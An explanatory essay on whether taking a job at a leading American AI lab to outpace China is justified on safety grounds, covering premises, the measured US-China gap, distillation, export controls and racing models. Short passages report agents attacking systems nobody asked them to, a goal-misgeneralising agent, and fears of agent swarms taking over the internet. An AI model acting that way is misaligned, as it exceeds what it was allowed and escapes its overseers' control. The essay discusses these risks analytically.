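# The AI race with China and whether joining a leading AI lab to help it win is justified on safety grounds

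## The safety argument for joining, premise by premise

The United States and China are competing, mostly through companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some people who join the leading American companies believe the technology could be catastrophically dangerous. They join anyway because they expect somebody to build it and think the world is safer if a careful American company does so before a Chinese one.

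People do act on this reasoning. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread critical of the AI company Anthropic, Samin reports that dozens of its staff work on making its models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they would refuse to do such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. As Samin describes it, their reason for joining depends on which company it is. Samin thinks they are mistaken, and "dozens" is only his impression.

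### The companies and the work

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China has more contenders, from more varied backgrounds. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that competed with the leaders for users. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six to seven months.

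At a frontier lab, capabilities work makes models more able, while safety work makes them more reliable, better understood or harder to misuse. Anthropic ran two exercises with its model Claude that show the difference. In one, Claude had to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. This is capabilities work because faster training allows more experiments and stronger models for the same money. In the other, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is safety work because people will face the same problem if AI systems become smarter than they are.

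The boundary is less clear in a real company than in those exercises. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Koehler (2023) judges that the vast majority of roles at such companies probably speed up AI progress, including many outside research and engineering. A recruiter who fills the training team, or a salesperson whose contracts pay for the next data centre, does capabilities work in this sense.

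### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Safety-minded applicants worry most about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would happen only if AI systems were able to undermine human control, tended to do so, and were deployed where they had the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, which also covers people passively handing control over.

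The tendency can arise without malice, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn from training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, and alignment is the work of preventing that.

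Experts disagree widely about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of these abilities, but well below the level required. By September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more alarmed. OpenAI agents had just attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

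The argument also relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that full recursive self-improvement had not yet happened, but that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. In the training-speed exercise, Claude achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of four times. People still chose which problems were worth working on.

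If AI systems can do the research that improves them, a small advantage might grow quickly, because the side with the better models would also have the better researchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among the best arguments for racing, since whoever first automates AI research could soon hold a decisive advantage over everyone else. But automated research could also advance AI faster than people can understand what they are building, so the prospect makes hurrying look more dangerous as well as making winning look more valuable.

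### Two reasons for wanting to win

People who say that America must win the AI race may mean different things. For some, the aim is national power. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

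Others aim to make the arrival of powerful AI less dangerous for everybody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was founded on the idea that by building carefully, "we could reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company.

People often give the two reasons, national power and safety, together. Trump also said that winning would help to deal with the risks, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest case for an American lead, discusses military balance and safety testing side by side. But a longer lead could serve national power just as well without making AI any safer, if the leader used all of it to go faster. Someone who joined for safety would then have lost the main reason for joining. The safety reason also requires the winning company to behave well, whereas any American winner will do for national power.

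This section considers only the safety reason for joining. A person may be motivated by both safety and power, but should know which is decisive, since it is easy to accept a job for safety reasons and then defend it with arguments about power.

### The eight premises

In its strongest form the argument needs eight claims.

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever abstains, and China is the near rival. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs chasing the frontier. A careful company that stepped aside would leave the field to others. Nor can anyone count on the rival stumbling: with dozens of Chinese firms building competitive models, as Gul points out, the failure of one or two would not remove China from the frontier.

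2. A longer lead makes development safer. A company with a competitor right behind it feels pressure to release models before testing them properly, and a government in that position hesitates to regulate. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months partly for this reason. Amodei adds that spare time is worth more than it used to be. The models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how alignment fails, but current ones reveal a great deal, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

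3. The outcome is worse if China's government leads. Authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to do the watching and the arresting. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove this limit, and also considers the safety practices of Chinese labs weaker than those of American ones.

4. Seeking dominance does not provoke dangers that cancel the gain. Dominance means an AI advantage that lets one state set terms others cannot resist. A government that sees a rival approaching such a position might race harder, steal, sabotage or strike first. Supporters have to believe that these reactions are unlikely, or less dangerous than the alternative. Anthropic regards the close race as the destabilising condition, and expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead.

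5. Slowing down or reaching an agreement would not do better. Amodei considers a halt infeasible. An agreement to limit the overall pace of AI would be very hard to secure, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat, a view of Amodei's that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports. Supporters also argue that alignment research needs frontier models to work on, so that slowing the models slows the research. They can still accept some slowing within the lead, which Amodei himself now urges.

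6. This company's lead is one that serves safety. The earlier premises concern countries, but a job is with one firm. A supporter has to think that this firm would spend its advantage on caution, or that its success would pull competitors towards safer habits, an effect Amodei calls the race to the top. Amodei concedes a tension here: the pull is stronger when the careful company is in front, but being in front also speeds up the whole field.

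7. One person's work changes the outcome. What matters is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. If the company would have hired somebody nearly as good, the new employee cannot claim the whole output of the post. The effect is the gap between the two candidates, plus whatever changes elsewhere because the other one did not get the job.

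8. Taking part is morally permissible. Good expected results do not settle this for everyone. A person might think it wrong to help impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, even if refusing would leave the risk slightly higher.

If all eight premises are true, joining makes a catastrophe less likely and no moral rule forbids it. The argument is serious, but it is hard for one person to judge because it covers questions ranging from Chinese industrial policy to the hiring pool for a single job.

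### What each kind of job requires

Someone who takes a capabilities job for this reason is helping to build more capable AI sooner, which they themselves consider dangerous. The work does good only through its effect on the lead, so the argument fails if any premise connecting the lead to safety is false.

A safety job can stand on less.

| Premise | Capabilities job | Safety job |
|---|---|---|
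| 1. AI is coming anyway, and China is near | Needed | Only the first half |
| 2. A longer lead is safer | Needed | Not needed |
| 3. A Chinese government lead is worse | Needed | Not needed |
| 4. Seeking dominance does not backfire | Needed | Not needed |
| 5. Slowing down would not do better | Needed | Not needed, unless the job helps to defeat a slowdown |
| 6. The company's lead serves safety | Needed | Weaker form: the company, or others, will use the research |
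| 7. One person changes the outcome | Needed | Needed |
| 8. Taking part is permissible | Needed | Needed, though the charge is usually lighter |

Joe Carlsmith is an example of the second kind. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Someone in such a job can think the race is a terrible idea, hope for a treaty, and still believe that a better-behaved Claude is worth having in the meantime.

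Critics think this excuses safety staff too easily. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems untouched. For example, if a researcher finds a way to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, the company might release the model six months earlier than it otherwise would have. The research would then have made the model safer but also sped up the race. To judge whether it did good on balance, the researcher would have to decide whether it is good for this company to move faster, so the premises in the middle of the table matter again. How much they matter depends on how much of the job's effect is acceleration.

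Security staff protect a lab's models from theft. Part of the value of this work is keeping the models from criminals. Another part is keeping them from Chinese competitors, which improves safety only if a lead over China does. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether a role improves safety. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* currently says that a role at one of these companies is the best option for some of its readers, that some of the roles might be extremely harmful, and that people should be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is doing harm.

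### How doubts compound

The safety case for taking a capabilities job depends on the whole chain of premises, so one false premise can defeat it. If the company would have hired an equally good engineer anyway, joining achieves almost nothing. If a longer lead does not make development safer, joining does harm, because the engineer has helped to hasten what they feared. Some supporters would then argue that the harm of a Chinese government lead is enough to justify the work. They may be right, but they have given up much of the safety argument and moved towards the one about power.

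Moderate doubts also add up faster than people tend to expect. Suppose someone finds every premise quite likely, and treats them as independent:

All eight premises at 90% each: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43  
All eight premises at 80% each: 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

So someone who is 90% sure of each step should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

Treating the premises as independent is a simplification, and it probably makes the combined probability too low. If a longer lead does make development safer, a careful company is more likely to use its lead well, and such correlations raise the combined probability. But it can't exceed the probability of the weakest premise, so serious doubt about one premise limits the total however strong the others are. Several of the premises are also matters of degree. A lead might make development only a little safer, or one employee might matter only slightly,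 and then the question is whether these small benefits outweigh the risks of going faster.

A 43% chance of helping to avert a catastrophe could be worth taking, even though it is below one half, if failure meant losing only a few years of someone's career. But failure in a capabilities job can do more harm than that, since the work may bring dangerous systems closer for everyone.

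## Measure the lead over China and find what sustains it

The argument for joining starts from the claim that China is close behind. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, mainly because they measure different things.

### Counting in months

One side's lead is how long the other side takes to match its best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The American lead averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

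In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models in these data scored about 145. The first American model to pass that level was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April with a score of 147, so by mid-December the gap was eight months. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops at once. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that uneven release dates cause another problem. Two models seldom have equal scores, so matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one above or below it makes the gap too short or too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

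The gap in ability that a one-month lead represents also depends on how fast AI is improving. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a gap of 8 points was worth about seven months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the closed ones by 8 points but only four months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier has sped up, since 8 points in four months is 24 points a year. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind even if the gap in ability hasn't shrunk. If AI research becomes largely automated, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger difference in what the models can do.

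### Why other measures disagree

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report made the race look nearly tied. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) put the gap between the top models at 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where the gap was 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Arena's users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and each vote changes the models' ratings much as a game changes chess players' ratings.

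A percentage gap in such ratings means little, because adding a thousand points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing how often each model wins. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer in roughly 56% of contests. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are also easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are weak evidence of which model can finish a day of difficult programming.

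The percentage gap is much bigger on harder tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and adds that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which set Chinese models back slightly.

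Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can be cited as evidence both that China is catching up and that it is still behind. The model reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But the American and British governments tested it together and judged it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire says in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

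The gap has not moved in only one direction either. NDTV reports that in mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware expected the gap to widen to as much as nine months by late November.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, though this is one analyst's judgement. The time before release matters to the safety argument because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research while nobody outside can copy from it.

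### What computing power predicts

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to work out how large the lead would be if Chinese labs could not copy. ChinaTalk sets out its reasoning:

1. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much AI compute, or computing power for AI, as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
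3. Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.
4. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI and others observe.

The second step relies on a rule of diminishing returns, in which every doubling of compute adds about the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months. In symbols, with *R* for the ratio of American to Chinese compute:

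lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ *R*

The 6.5 months that Chinese companies gain from distillation are then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving them four times as many chips.

The result depends on the ratio, and estimates of the ratio have varied. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from a tenfold American advantage, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* from a fivefold one. The same formula would give leads of about 11 and 7.5 months. With a fivefold advantage, distillation worth 6.5 months would put China only one month behind, much closer than Epoch AI has ever found it. It is also unclear what the ratio of 16 refers to, since ChinaTalk applies it to the leading labs and 80,000 Hours to the two countries.

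Companies also don't spend all their compute on training. Both countries divide their chips among many firms and uses, as AI Futures Project points out, and American labs have far more customers to serve. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can weaken a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. A Chinese lab may gather enough chips to train one impressive model but too few to run thousands of experiments or serve the people who want to use it.

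The agreement in the fourth step is also weaker support than it seems. Thirteen months minus 6.5 matches the observed gap only if distillation explains the whole difference, leaving nothing for theft, clever engineering or models that American labs have not released. If the true lead is nine months, subtracting it from the 13 months attributed to compute leaves only four for everything Chinese labs gain by following. IFP also had few experiments from which to estimate the value of distillation. The best known come from DeepSeek, which trained small models on the outputs of its own strongest model. In one case, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, training on 800,000 examples raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The gain is large, but using a stronger model to improve a small one is easier than building a model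 that competes at the frontier.

Judging by IFP's rough figures, Chinese labs probably get a substantial part of their speed from American ones, but the figures are too imprecise to show whether that part amounts to three months or eight.

### Drafting

ChinaTalk uses "drafting", the cycling term for riding close behind someone to meet less wind, to describe all the ways a follower advances faster because someone is ahead. These include distillation and waiting to buy training material. American labs pay high prices for new datasets and for the simulated tasks on which models practise, and the sellers often offer the same material to others months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical comparison of two identical labs, the one that waits gets the same training for a tenth of the price and can spend the savings elsewhere. Chinese labs can also reuse methods that Americans have shown to work, and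 spies can steal unpublished ones.

Ideas also spread without spies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes channels including gossip, researchers who change jobs, and labs that rebuild a method from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done. Several other labs had their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

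The largest dispute is about distillation, though nobody doubts that it happens on a large scale. Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges by September, of which Alibaba accounted for 151 million. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can choose which skills to copy. Chinese labs have concentrated on software. MiniMax made about 13 million of the earlier 16 million exchanges and aimed at agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs by itself.

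The number of exchanges does not show how much ability passed from one model to the other. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed", but notes that other use may have gone undetected. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model's reasoning an excellent start, but thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft sees a larger effect, estimating in the Hindustan Times article that the gap could almost double without distillation.

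Chinese labs may also be more efficient. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Moonshot found a way to train models in a less precise number format that takes less compute, and that distillation only partly explains how Chinese labs achieve so much with so few resources. Greater efficiency probably can't account for most of the difference, because a lab with more compute can try more ideas, and American labs can also use the Chinese inventions that work.

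Since late summer 2026, American labs have been running something close to an experiment on this question by making their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, look for accounts that seem to be harvesting data, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic has also begun to charge for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost the company 5–7% of its revenue.

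The early results suggest that distillation matters. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that defences against distillation were part of the reason. Another said the defences had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. Both sources are anonymous, and new limits on chips that arrived in the same month may also have contributed. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

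Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. The defences are weakest in coding, the skill that contributes most to automating AI research, because hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't hide its actions. ChinaTalk points out that when Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can see every action. A Chinese lab can record those actions, check whether the code works and train on the successes.

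Copying by Chinese labs complicates the case for taking a capabilities job. An engineer who improves the best American model also gives Chinese labs a better model to copy, so China gets part of the benefit. If copying recovers a fixed share of the lead, pushing the frontier forward by a month lengthens the lead by less than a month. If copying is instead worth a fixed number of months, the lead grows by the full month. A single estimate of 6.5 months is consistent with either possibility. Chinese labs' reliance on American models also affects what a slowdown in America would do to the lead.

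### Chips and export controls

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls. These are limits that America and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed for the best chips, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. China is also short of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

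China has far more compute than its factories could supply, because it uses American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of the trade is legal. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect the domestic chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, in one case after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

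Renting has been the biggest channel for Chinese companies to get access to Nvidia's best chips. A company that could not import the chips could legally rent them in another country. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

The US government acted against this in November 2026. A new rule, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It covers rented computing above roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators who already sell such services to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs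 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on its chips. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its foreign computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. For the industry as a whole, the formula can roughly estimate the effect. If the rule halved Chinese compute and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise from 16 to 32 and the lead would grow by a little over three months. If distillation still worked, the lead would then be just under ten months.

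Whether the rule cuts so deeply depends on enforcement. Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, warned in an article carried by NDTV that officials would have to monitor data centres across several countries. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need. But pressure has worked before. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

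Over time the controls may become less effective, because they give Chinese companies a reason to make Huawei's chips work. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to American decisions.

### Talent, electricity and data

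People who expect China to overtake often point to resources that model comparisons leave out. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines three of them and finds none is likely to soon change who leads.

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American ones do and have fewer chips for experiments. These figures are weak evidence about younger researchers who never left China, and 80,000 Hours notes that more of China's graduates are staying to work at home. Talent is the most plausible of the three long-term threats to the American lead, though its effects would take years to appear.

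China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and more electricity doesn't help a lab that lacks chips. Cheap power lets a company run less efficient chips in larger numbers, so China's electricity advantage would matter more if Huawei could make enough of them.

The claim about data is the weakest. Labs on both sides train mostly on the same internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. China's large platforms seldom share their data, even with each other. Surveillance records are also poor material for post-training, in which a model practises specific tasks after learning from raw text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, and Qian cites an estimate that it took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

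### What China is racing for

China may be close behind the United States in AI but have different goals. Much of its official policy is about using AI widely. The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects more from wide adoption and from AI in physical machines.

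There is also evidence that Chinese developers want to lead. China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, although Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States permanently by then. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models, reportedly in part for fear of American sanctions. According to a Chinese news report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang also thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

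A Chinese company short of chips would copy American labs whether or not it hoped to lead one day, because copying takes less compute. Present behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese labs would do if they had as much compute as American ones. The evidence suggests that China is a capable follower, that its leading companies would like to be in front, and that its government wants AI used throughout the economy. There is much less evidence of a national project to build superintelligence before America does. Someone who takes a job at a leading lab because they believe China is about to overtake America needs evidence of such a project, or good reason to think that following will turn into leading.

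### Checking a claim that China is catching up

A good test case is the claim in *Crossed Wires* (2026), an April column in Daily Maverick, that DeepSeek's new V4 model is a sign that China might gradually be winning the AI race.

- Find out which models stand on each side. The column cited V4's lead over open-source rivals, which leaves out the closed American models at the frontier.
- Ask who ran the tests. DeepSeek supplied the V4 results itself. The UK's AI Security Institute later matched the model with closed ones that were four to seven months older.
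- Convert percentages and ratings into months, and look at several kinds of task. Chat, coding and cyber skills can give quite different answers.
- Check the date. The gap is always smallest just after a big Chinese release, and two or three years of data are more informative than one launch.
- When the claim concerns researchers, power stations or government plans, look for the step that turns them into better models. In 2026 that step usually requires chips.
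- Ask whether the progress would continue with nobody ahead to copy. A lab can keep closing the distance for years by drafting and still have no way to pass.
- Consider what the speaker sells. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called China "nanoseconds behind" while arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell it more chips. Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, sells the model that Chinese labs are copying.

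## Test whether a longer lead makes development safer

The second premise is that a longer lead makes development safer. A company that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can hold back a new model for six months, study it, and still come first. But this makes development safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety and the follower doesn't respond by taking bigger risks.

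Nobody has observed a complete race to dangerous AI, so the evidence comes from mathematical models of how rational competitors would behave and from experiments in which people race for small sums of money. This evidence gives some support to the premise that a longer lead makes development safer, but only under certain conditions.

### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, which stands for everything that makes it good at building AI. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

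score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team builds a safe AI first, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

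Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and write Δ for the gap between the best team and the second best. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader wins with a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, and winning that way would be worth about 0.4. Losing to the leader is also worth 0.4 (0.8 times 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.9, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth more than the 0.45 it would get by losing, so the follower would cut its safety and overtake.

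With a lead of only 0.1, the same reasoning leaves the leader at a safety level of 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 20% for the wide lead. Enmity changes these figures a great deal:

| Enmity | Chance of disaster, narrow lead (0.1) | Chance of disaster, wide lead (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |

In this model, a longer lead makes development safer, and so does lower enmity. Until the leader reaches complete safety, halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave safety unchanged.

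The model measures a lead in units of capability, where one unit is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If skipping all safety work would save an AI lab 14 months, the American lead of about seven months would count as 0.5, and at maximum enmity the leader would accept a 50% chance of disaster. If skipping it would save only three months, the same lead would be more than enough for complete safety. Nobody knows the right figure for a real lab, so the model can't show whether seven months is a long lead or a short one.

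The model also leaves out the pace of the race as a whole. Its equations include no harm from powerful AI arriving sooner, so in the model an engineer who strengthens the leading team can only help. It therefore doesn't address the worry that capabilities work brings dangerous AI closer.

### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

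A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner will be reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they learn that they are nearly equal. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so the risk is higher when capabilities are public. At low enmity, the opposite can be true. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

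The models that American and Chinese labs release are fairly close in capability, which anyone can check by testing them. Their unreleased work is harder to judge.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. In their model of two states, the odds of winning depend on the gap in scores and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

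odds that the leader wins = exp(*m* × gap in scores)

At a decisiveness of 6, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 65% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.5 gives it 95%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning.

The effect of knowing a rival's progress also depends on how much luck decides the race. States compete harder when they learn they are close and less when they learn they are far apart. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, is above about 6. Recursive self-improvement would probably make the race more decisive, so learning that China is close behind would be more likely to make American labs careless.

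A lead is also of little use if the leader doesn't know it has one. During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but Teller and others were still worried when the first test went ahead in 1945. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

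Emery-Xu and colleagues give another example from the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it, and the missile race was more about the number of weapons than careless engineering. But the cases do show how a government can waste a lead by overestimating its rival. Exaggerated claims about Chinese AI could have the same effect.

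### What the follower does

In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real follower would keep building and testing, and its accidents could hurt everybody. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution while the benefit is partly shared. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving winner and loser equal influence over the risk lowers the safety they choose by up to 45%.

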